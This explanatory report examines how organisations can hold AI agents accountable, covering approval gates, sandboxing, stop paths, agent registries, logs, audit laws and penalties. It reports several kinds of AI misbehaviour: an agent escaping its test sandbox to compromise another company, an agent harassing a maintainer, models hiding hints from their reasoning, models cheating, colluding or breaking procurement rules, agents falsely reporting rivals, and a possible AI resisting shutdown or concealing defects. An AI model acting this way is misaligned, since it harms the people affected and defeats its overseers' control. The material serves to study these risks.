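Approval takes time. If one person had to approve all 1,000 payments in an hour, she would have 3.6 seconds for each and would soon stop reading them. The company therefore has to select the few payments that need her attention, and a bad selection rule can make her approval worthless. One option is to use DeBardeleben's "uncertainty gates", which refuse an action when the authorization or the context is unclear. For the furniture company, a new bank account number should be enough reason to hold a payment.

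### Staging, reversal and stopping

Organizations often have people practise where mistakes do little harm, as when trainee pilots start in a flight simulator. *Staged execution* is the software equivalent. The agent first works in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it cannot affect other systems, or puts its actions in a queue for later release. The furniture company could have its agent prepare payments during the day and release them the next morning. IMDA also advises deployers to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them.

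Staging creates a false sense of security if the test differs from real work or if nobody inspects the queue. The barrier can also fail. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Some mistakes get past staging, so it helps if someone can undo them. Bookkeepers correct a wrong entry with a second one, and shops take back goods. Engineers can save a copy of a system's settings before an agent changes them and restore the copy if necessary. But undoing an action does not always undo its effects. The scientists can restore the original tolerance in a minute, yet they would also have to find every result that relied on the bad run.

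A case study in IMDA's framework shows how a company can use reversibility to set an agent's scope. Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
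|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos describes everything in the largest group as fully reversible, which seems too optimistic for access requests. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, the company can withdraw it, but that person will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

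The last resort is a *stop path*, such as the emergency button on a factory machine. An employer can suspend a clerk and take back her keys, and a deployer can disable an agent's login or shut the agent down. DeBardeleben wants the stop path to lie outside the agent, so that it still works if the agent malfunctions. It also has to be quick. If the finance director takes 15 minutes to notice a problem and disable the login, an agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour will have made 250 more, worth up to $2.5 million if the only limit is $10,000 a payment. She also has to stop every sub-agent that has its own access. Companies rarely use stop paths, so they should rehearse them.

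### Agent identity and registration

Limits on a particular agent work only if other systems can identify which agent is acting. For example, a bank cannot apply an invoice agent's limits if the agent logs in with a clerk's credentials.

Employers use staff records and personal logins to solve this problem for people. IMDA recommends similar measures for AI agents. Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and a central catalogue should list it and its permissions. Records should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Permissions should normally expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and the agent should not be able to transfer them.

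The framework also says that each identity should lead to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent is enough for accountability only if its own entry leads to a person or a department, because otherwise someone who looks up the agent will find only other software.

IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems fit agents poorly. These systems are typically designed for one individual with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or create sub-agents.

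A company's catalogue is also of little use to outsiders. In November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, proposed a registry in which other parties could check an agent's identity and mandate. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but left open whether the country would need a national registry. She said that agents cannot answer for the people they act for, and that confidence in agents depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

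Singapore already has smaller projects under way. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal registry of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and others to find out whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify agents.

A registry cannot do much about agents whose operators never register them. The OpenClaw agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer had accounts that passed for human, so a registry would have helped only if the websites it used had recognized it as an agent and turned away unregistered ones. Registration also doesn't establish that a particular action was within scope. The furniture company's agent could be properly registered and still pay the forged invoice.

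### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

IMDA's framework brings most of these limits together. The first version appeared in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement. The current one, Version 1.5, dates from May 2026, with an update in June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance, not a statute, and it has four parts:

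- Assess the risks and limit them before deployment.
- Make people meaningfully accountable.
- Build technical controls, test them and monitor the agent in use.
- Give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

The assessment considers how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. An agent that can change data is riskier than one that can only read it, and an agent that follows a fixed procedure is more predictable than one that plans its own work. Version 1.5 also advises caution when a system is complex or uses agents from outside suppliers, because a deployer may have less visibility and control over them. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, addresses the supplier risk by confining the agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own system unless MSD decides otherwise.

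The framework also applies its advice to OpenClaw, which came with few security controls. It warns against running an unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle financial transactions. It also warns against creating a single "all-powerful" agent and recommends several agents with narrow roles instead. Where possible, the surrounding system should enforce human approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its prompt.

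This is sound advice, but the case studies are weak evidence that it works, because the companies wrote about their own systems. Dayos, for example, reports that its agent cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year but gives no error rate. Independent testing could provide some of the missing evidence. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that in October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for the firms that test AI.

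## How conduct is explained and judged

The furniture company's finance director can't decide who is to blame for the $40,000 payment until she knows what happened. In the version with the clerk, she starts with the records. The bank statement shows that someone used the clerk's login to send the money to a new account. She asks the clerk to explain, and the clerk says the supplier's name and the amount matched the purchase order. The director asks whether the clerk noticed the new account number. The clerk did, but her supervisor had told her to stop bothering suppliers with phone calls. The supervisor's emails confirm this, so the director finds that the clerk followed a bad instruction.

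The director's inquiry moved from a record to an explanation, then to questioning and a finding. The questioning mattered because the bank statement alone made the clerk look responsible. It worked because the clerk remembered something that wasn't in the payment records, and the director could check what the clerk said against the emails.

Other forums follow similar steps more formally. Internal auditors check whether a company's procedures work, and they often report to a committee of the board so that the managers they examine can't suppress the results. The board can question the finance director herself. A regulator can often demand documents that the company would rather keep private, and a court can make witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination. Courts can also reach a finding when evidence is missing. In *Moffatt*, for example, Air Canada's defence based on contract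 terms failed because the airline never produced the contract.

### Many hands and accountability sinks

Even a thorough inquiry may not find anyone to blame, sometimes because so many people contributed to a decision that nobody can tell who is responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" among government officials in 1980. He thought each official should be judged by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and that it was a mistake to blame only the person at the top or the whole group.

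At the furniture company, an IT manager may have let the forged email through, the supervisor discouraged phone calls, and the director herself may have approved a budget that left nobody to check new bank details. Each contribution looks minor on its own. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the problem also arises between companies, where a developer can say it only used someone else's component. When AI agents create sub-agents, the number of contributors can also grow faster than anyone can trace them.

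Dan Davies describes a different failure, the *accountability sink*, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It is an arrangement, such as a rulebook or a computer system, that keeps the people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. Suppose the real timber supplier phones to ask for its $40,000. The employee who answers can see only that the system lists the invoice as paid. She can't reopen it, and the manager who chose the system never hears about the call.

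A better investigation may solve the problem of many hands by establishing who did what, but it won't remove an accountability sink. The company may already know who chose the system, and the supplier still needs to reach someone who can reopen the invoice.

### What a log establishes

If an AI agent paid the invoice, the director has a log instead of a witness. A good log records what the agent received, what data it looked up, which tools it used and what it sent. It might show that the agent opened the invoice at 9:14:07, matched it to a purchase order two seconds later and paid $40,000 to an account ending in 7712. Few clerks could remember a payment so precisely, but the company has to store the log where the agent can't edit it.

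The log may show that the agent read the new account number, but it does not show why the agent paid or whether the number affected the decision. It also does not show whether the agent had the authority to make the payment, because that depends on the company's instructions. One engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that he could trace a problem in traditional software to line 300 of a particular file, but that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to point to a cause.

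The company can test a software agent in a way it cannot test a clerk, by running it many times on the same invoice and changing only the account number. If the agent pays just as often whether the account is known or new, the number probably played no part in the original decision. The test requires the same version of the model and the same surrounding data, but the model's supplier may have since replaced that version.

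### Stated reasoning

The director could also ask the agent why it paid. An opinion piece in Observer warns that a model will answer such a question with a plausible explanation generated after the fact, which can misrepresent what drove its output. People also invent reasons for their actions, but a court can punish a witness for lying.

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they act. This text is better evidence of why a model acted than a later explanation, because it can influence the action, but it may leave out something important. Anthropic researchers tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases,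 and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, was more encouraging. It found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning were much better at detecting misbehaviour than monitors that saw only its actions and final output. The two findings are compatible, because an investigator who reads that an agent plans to get around a restriction knows where to look, but she can't conclude from the absence of such a statement that the agent had no such plan.

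### A missing handoff

Explanations are harder to obtain when several companies' systems contribute to one decision. The Observer piece describes a hypothetical case that its author expects to be realistic in a few years. One agent helps a doctor with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent checks and dispenses it, and a drone delivers the wrong medication.

Suppose the patient is allergic to penicillin and receives amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The companies' logs might contain the following entries.

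| System | Log |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic agent | Found penicillin allergy in patient's file. Sent summary to prescribing agent. |
| Prescribing agent | Received summary. Found no allergy. Prescribed amoxicillin, with doctor's approval. |
| Pharmacy's agent | Received valid prescription. Dispensed amoxicillin. |
| Drone | Delivered package to correct address. |

Each log is a complete record of its own system's actions, and every entry can be accurate. But nobody kept a copy of the summary that passed between the two agents, so an investigator can't tell whether the diagnostic agent left the allergy out, it was lost in transfer or the prescribing agent overlooked it. The patient will probably blame the doctor or the pharmacist because she can see them.

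As a simple technical remedy, both companies could store the exact message under a shared reference number, so that an investigator could compare what one sent with what the other received. The Observer piece calls for a common standard for such records but expects progress to be slow, partly because a record that traces a handoff also shows which company is at fault, which gives each company a reason not to keep one. Large buyers could require the records in their contracts, as insurers and buyers did with aircraft maintenance records. Courts could also rule against a company that fails to produce a record it had a duty to keep.

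### Auditability and accountability

Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* that organizations that use AI are gaining auditability while losing accountability. He uses *auditability* to mean the ability to reconstruct a decision and check whether people followed the procedure. In his example, a company rejects a job applicant with the help of software. The data scientist can explain the model, the personnel specialists the variables they selected, and the recruiter how she interpreted the recommendation, but none of them can answer for the rejection as a whole.

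Auditability and accountability can each exist without the other. In the *Moffatt* case, the tribunal held Air Canada accountable without needing to know how the chatbot had produced its answer. A forum can judge conduct from a poor record if it is clear who has to answer for the result.

Heilbrunn's claim about a trend is weaker. His unrefereed paper relies on examples and the philosophers Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt rather than data. A proper test might compare organizations before and after they improved their records, and count how often people who complained got an answer from someone with the power to change the decision. Decades before companies used AI agents, Thompson was also describing officials whom nobody could hold responsible. The missing handoff suggests that auditability grows unevenly, since companies have more reason to document their own compliance than to keep records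 that could be used to blame them.

The mechanism he proposes is still plausible. If a manager marks an employee as underperforming based on a dashboard, she can defend the decision by showing that she followed procedure, and people may stop asking whether it was right. The Observer piece recommends naming one person for each AI system, with authority to change it or shut it down. That person would answer for the system much as a manager answers for a team without reading every email. Better logs would help. Without the authority, the person would have what Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility", which exists only on paper.

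### Constitutive AI unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim than Heilbrunn. They use the term *constitutive AI unaccountability* for arrangements in which nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort".

The researchers began by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, in March 2026. The search returned 472 results, of which 14 remained after they screened titles and abstracts. Following citations gave them 31 candidates, and they kept 15 after reading the full texts. They coded 315 passages from these papers and 248 paragraphs from 27 interviews with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical specialists, which they had conducted for a broader project. They derived 20 conditions in nine categories from this material and turned each into a diagnostic question, such as whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed.

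They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. The project has hundreds of contributors but no designated owner, its licence disclaims liability, and it has no central kill switch. The agent posted an apology and immediately kept submitting changes to other projects. The researchers found no sign of the other three conditions: people deferring to the system's judgment, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

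Some of the 17 conditions are more serious than others. A project can name an owner under existing rules, and legislators can change who is liable, but no reform will make current software feel remorse. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and place the conditions on a continuum. Only those at the far end fit the phrase "regardless of effort", and even there the law can hold people liable instead. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is unusually autonomous, which may partly explain the high count. The study is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often accountability is impossible.

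Its interviews did show that some people who build or operate AI systems are unaware of the professional standards that apply to them, a practical problem the 15 papers had not identified. Publishing more standards may therefore achieve little by itself.

### Who judges AI developers

AI developers still do much of the testing of their own models. Courts, regulators, journalists and outside researchers also judge them, but often only after something has gone wrong, as with the investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit can also end before a court reaches a finding. The Observer piece describes how a Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to an AI companion, died by suicide. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but the parties settled in January 2026.

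Two US states and the White House have since turned to independent auditors, who could examine developers before harm occurs. Their measures had the following status in early December 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers get an audit? | Yes, the largest must get one every year | No | No, but six companies have promised to hire an auditor |
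| What does the auditor check? | Compliance with the law's safety requirements | Internal controls that state law requires | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work |
| When does it start? | Annual audits start in 2028 | Auditors must register by 2029 | Companies are to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and parts of it take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois is the first state to require an audit every year, and the requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to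 apply.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the signing, has the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry them out. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

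TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The bill limits this problem by having the auditor check the developer against a safety framework that the developer has written. But a developer with an undemanding framework will find it easier to pass. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, so an auditor would have no reason to look into a forged invoice. The bill defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

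California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks can also apply for a state credential as Independent Verification Organizations.

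An audit under SB 813 may help a company that is later sued over harm from its model, because the law makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how much weight courts will give the audit. On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to speed up both laws and asked for recommendations by November 16 on stronger measures, including on-site auditors at AI companies.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary document. Each company promises to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor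 or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

The accord is still at an early stage. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on December 3 to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and aim to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

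Congress could still override the state audit rules. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that no federal statute had yet done so. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new third-party auditing duties on AI developers. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed changing the bill to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

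## What consequences do and who can bear them

Once the furniture company's finance director knows why the $40,000 went to the wrong account, she can dismiss the clerk if she thinks the clerk was careless. Dismissal will stop the clerk from paying another forged invoice there, and it may prompt her colleagues to check bank details. But the company will still owe the timber supplier $40,000, and if the supervisor keeps telling clerks not to phone suppliers, the next clerk may make the same mistake.

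Consequences can do four different jobs, and dismissal does only some of them.

| Job | Clerk | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deterrence*: discouraging wrongdoing in advance | Fear of dismissal or prison | Fear of fines and lost business | Disputed |
| *Compensation*: making up the victim's loss | Limited by her savings | Payment from assets or insurance | None of its own |
| *Removal from power*: preventing a repeat by the same actor | Dismissal, loss of a professional licence, prison | Loss of a licence, exclusion from public contracts | Shutdown, loss of access |
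| *Correction*: fixing the cause | Training, closer supervision | New procedures, an outside monitor | Retraining, new instructions, fewer tools |

Consequences that serve different purposes don't all have to fall on the same party. Anyone can compensate the supplier, but a threat deters only if it reaches someone who can still choose to act differently.

### When a penalty deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed a simple account of deterrence. Someone who cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, is larger than the gain:

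probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping safety checks and has a 10% chance of getting caught. A $5 million fine would cost it only $500,000 on average, so skipping the checks would still pay. The company would break even at $20 million, so only a larger fine would make skipping the checks unprofitable.

Now suppose everything the company owns, including the $2 million it saved, is worth $5 million. A court can order it to pay $50 million but can't collect more than $5 million. The company's expected loss is therefore at most $500,000, a quarter of what it gains, and no fine is large enough to deter it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*. Owners can create the problem deliberately by putting a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets. A company could do the same with the business that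 runs its AI agents.

A regulator can respond by inspecting more often, since the company would lose more than it gains on average if the chance of detection rose above 40%. It can also require companies to hold enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they might do. Or it can threaten managers with personal penalties, because a manager of a company with no money can still lose her career or go to prison.

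Employees are often easier to deter than companies, because a dismissed clerk may lose months of pay over a theft of a few hundred dollars. But the condition applies only if the actor weighs the odds of being punished. A clerk who believes a forged invoice is real doesn't do this, so the threat of dismissal can at most make her take more care. Under the condition, a small chance of a large penalty also deters as much as a large chance of a small one, whereas criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

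### Companies and the people inside them

When a court fines a company, its shareholders bear the loss, while the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus and left.

Removing a whole company from power can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2002 a US jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies and collapsed, and thousands of employees who had no part in the Enron work lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

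US prosecutors often prefer to settle with large companies. In a *deferred prosecution agreement*, a company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms, sometimes under an outside monitor. Prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps its promises. The agreement can fund compensation and correct bad procedures without destroying the company, but it does less to deter managers if none of them faces charges.

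In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that US federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in connection with 104 of the agreements (34%), and most of those charged were middle managers rather than top executives. The low share doesn't prove that prosecutors let guilty people go, because when many people contribute to an offense, there may be no single person who knew enough to be guilty. The share may also have changed since then, because in 2015 the Justice Department began to require companies that wanted credit for cooperating to disclose what they knew about the individuals involved.

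The UK tries to settle in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. Under its Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalize her even if she didn't cause the breach herself, provided they can show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

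In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform built by a supplier, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the regime for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed its supplier properly. The fine was small and came five years after the failure, but Abarca couldn't argue that the system was someone else's work, because overseeing the supplier was his job. A bank could write the same duty into the statement of responsibilities of a manager whose department uses AI agents.

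### Compensation, removal and correction

An AI agent currently owns nothing, so it cannot pay the timber supplier, but few clerks could pay $40,000 either. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, and the furniture company owes the supplier for the timber whoever misdirected the payment. As long as the company is solvent, the supplier is no worse off when an AI agent makes the mistake than when a clerk does.

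If the furniture company dismisses the clerk, a different person takes her place, but if it shuts down the AI agent and starts another copy of the same model with the same instructions and tools, it gets the same agent back. The same model may also be paying invoices at a hundred other companies, and the furniture company can't stop that.

A developer can often withdraw a model from everyone at once, but it cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. DeBardeleben recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models by the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. Nobody had to show that the models had done anything wrong, whereas an employer might well have to show misconduct before dismissing a clerk.

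Software's clearest advantage may be that it is easier to correct. A company that wants its clerks to check new account numbers has to train each of them and hope they remember. If it uses an AI agent, it can make one change that applies to every copy, then test that change on the forged invoice a thousand times. The change may still fail on an invoice that looks different, and retraining a model to fix one fault can introduce others.

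So a company can often remove or correct an AI agent, and it can compensate the agent's victims itself. Deterrence is harder to replace.

### Accountability asymmetry

The prospect of dismissal can influence a clerk's behavior. DeBardeleben argues that the prospect of shutdown has no such effect on an AI agent. Engineers can retrain the model, take away its tools or end the deployment, but none of this gives the agent a personal stake in what happens next. It has no career to protect, and prison cannot deter it. The consequences therefore fall on the people and organizations around it, an imbalance called the accountability asymmetry.

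He argues that people and AI agents differ in when consequences affect them. Consequences weigh on the scientist with the failed simulation before she acts, whereas an AI agent is only adjusted afterwards. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or on people behaving better than machines, and he expects many AI systems to outperform many people.

DeBardeleben considers the reply that we already treat machinery this way, since nobody holds an autopilot accountable and the manufacturer and the airline answer for it. He largely agrees and does not want to make AI systems legal persons. But a deployer's liability can affect what an agent does only through the precautions the deployer took beforehand.

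Companies have a milder version of the same mismatch, since shareholders pay for managers' decisions. A regime like the UK's can reduce it by imposing consequences on the manager who made the decision. In an AI-only system, no person makes the decision. A regulator can penalize the manager who deployed the agent, but she may never have seen the invoice it paid.

One objection is that the asymmetry may not last. Future systems might develop a lasting interest in continuing to operate or keeping a good reputation, and penalties could then deter them much as they deter people. DeBardeleben accepts this is possible in principle. But he says most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about themselves, and a language model often retains nothing between calls unless developers add a memory.

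He also doubts that anyone should deliberately give a system such an interest. A system that wanted to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. Trying to recreate punishment could then turn a problem of delegation into one of evasion. Penalties would help only if people could impose them reliably without giving the system new reasons to escape control.

People also hide their mistakes to avoid punishment, and some institutions give up a little deterrence to prevent this. US aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their unintentional violations. The same approach might work for an AI system that people could inspect well. DeBardeleben's worry is most serious for a system that is better at hiding faults than people are at finding them.

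A penalty can deter an agent without threatening its existence. An agent instructed to earn a profit may avoid fines because they reduce the profit, even if it has no interest in its own future. Several recent experiments have tested whether AI agents respond to such penalties.

### Fines and suspensions in simulated markets

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three kinds of AI equivalents to the fines, bans and prison terms that people face for fixing prices. They are lowering the agent's reward or rejecting its output, taking away capabilities such as tools or shared memory, and restricting its access to the network where agents interact.

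Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested fines and suspensions in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could avoid competing if each made mostly one product. The researchers used six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions:

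- The firms had no rules against collusion.
- Each firm's instructions contained a written ban on collusion.
- Software watched the market for signs of collusion and moved offenders from a warning to a fine to suspension, with ways to return to good standing.

The researchers designed the penalties using a version of Becker's condition, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from fines and suspension, and Δπ is the extra profit a firm makes each round by colluding.

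Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the simulations without rules and 5.6% of those with penalties. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

The result shows that penalties can change what AI agents do even though the agents have no careers and no fear of prison. It is unclear which part of the arrangement worked, because in every round the firms that faced penalties also received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover. These repeated reminders may explain some of the effect.

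### When stating a fine backfires

Mentioning a fine can also make an AI agent less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate that a state regulation required. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver.

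When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose one every time. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but the other seven did so less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 100% to 48%.

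Breaking the rule saved $2,400, the same as the fine, so breaking it was profitable unless an audit was certain. The models that changed their behaviour acted as Becker's account predicts, but only after the researchers gave them numbers to compare. Okamoto and colleagues liken this to a study of day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When the centres introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra time.

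Some of the models, however, weighed the costs poorly. In another version, the instructions said that certified suppliers were not mandatory but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The expected fine was now much larger than the saving, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time. The statement that certification was optional seems to have influenced its choices more than the expected fine did.

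When the models broke the rule, they had seldom overlooked it. Their stated reasoning mentioned it in 96% of the more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments. The fine would have fallen on the company, not on the assistant, as a real fine would. The twelve models differed so much under identical instructions that a deployer can't assume an agent will treat such a fine as a reason to obey, and has to test the model it plans to use.

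### Threats of shutdown

A threat of shutdown comes closer than a fine to testing whether an agent has a stake of its own, since a fine tests whether it protects its employer's money. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on three models that cheated on tasks (GPT-5.6, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model). They cheated in 68% of trials without added pressure and in 67% under threat of shutdown. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%.

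The threat's apparent lack of effect may suggest that the models did not care about staying in operation. But the researchers used the threat to apply pressure, not to punish cheating, so the result is little help in judging whether such a punishment would deter it. The comparison is also weaker evidence because they devised it after seeing their main results.

They also tried a cue that suggested a "guardian", criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence. As with fines, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of trials without the cue and 75% with it, while the other two models' cheating rates barely changed.

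### Agents that punish one another

Human groups often enforce their rules without a regulator. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how many tokens to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and players can then pay to punish those who gave little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with language models in this game. The chance to punish tends to raise people's contributions, but the models did not follow this pattern.

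The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who had contributed more, so their penalties couldn't encourage generosity. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones might choose their targets better.

More capable agents can misuse penalties on purpose. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. The researchers made half of the agents in each simulation bad, either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or by telling them to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused agent and ended its rewards.

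The bad agents given the harmful training soon reported innocent competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, these bad agents mostly reported real violations, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

Having a small model check each report improved outcomes in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, but an agent whose false report failed could file another. Removing everyone who filed a false report was too harsh on good agents that made an honest mistake. Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable method gave every agent a reliability score and put less weight on reports from agents with low scores. The score started at 2/3, and each further false report counted more heavily than the one before. With one setting of the formula, a first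 correct report would raise the score to 3/4, while a first false report would lower it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents their methods removed, not whether the threat of removal made the rest behave better, so their results are evidence more about removal from power than about deterrence. The results also show why a forum needs to question an accusation before acting on it, even when every party is software.

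### What missing accountability costs a deployer

If an AI agent cannot bear consequences, the company that replaces a clerk with one takes on more of them itself. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, include this in a formal model of when an organization should replace a person. Their principle is that AI should take over a task if and only if:

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(human) + λR(human)

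C is the cost of having the AI system or the person do the task, R is the risk, and λ is how heavily the organization weighs that risk. The AI system's risk consists of errors, legal exposure and damage to the organization's reputation. Banerjee and Singh argue that all three are higher in jobs that require accountability, because an AI system can't be liable or lose a reputation of its own. A large enough risk penalty can make a person the better choice even if the software is much cheaper to run.

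They illustrate the model with a professional services firm of 341 people. The wages and software costs are based on published figures, but the risk penalties are assumptions. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Position | Person, including risk | AI running cost | AI risk penalty | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 368.6 | 14.9 | 180.0 | 194.9 |
| Senior manager | 265.4 | 13.8 | 120.0 | 133.8 |
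| Manager | 191.7 | 12.8 | 75.0 | 87.8 |
| Junior manager | 139.1 | 11.8 | 45.0 | 56.8 |
| Analyst | 101.5 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

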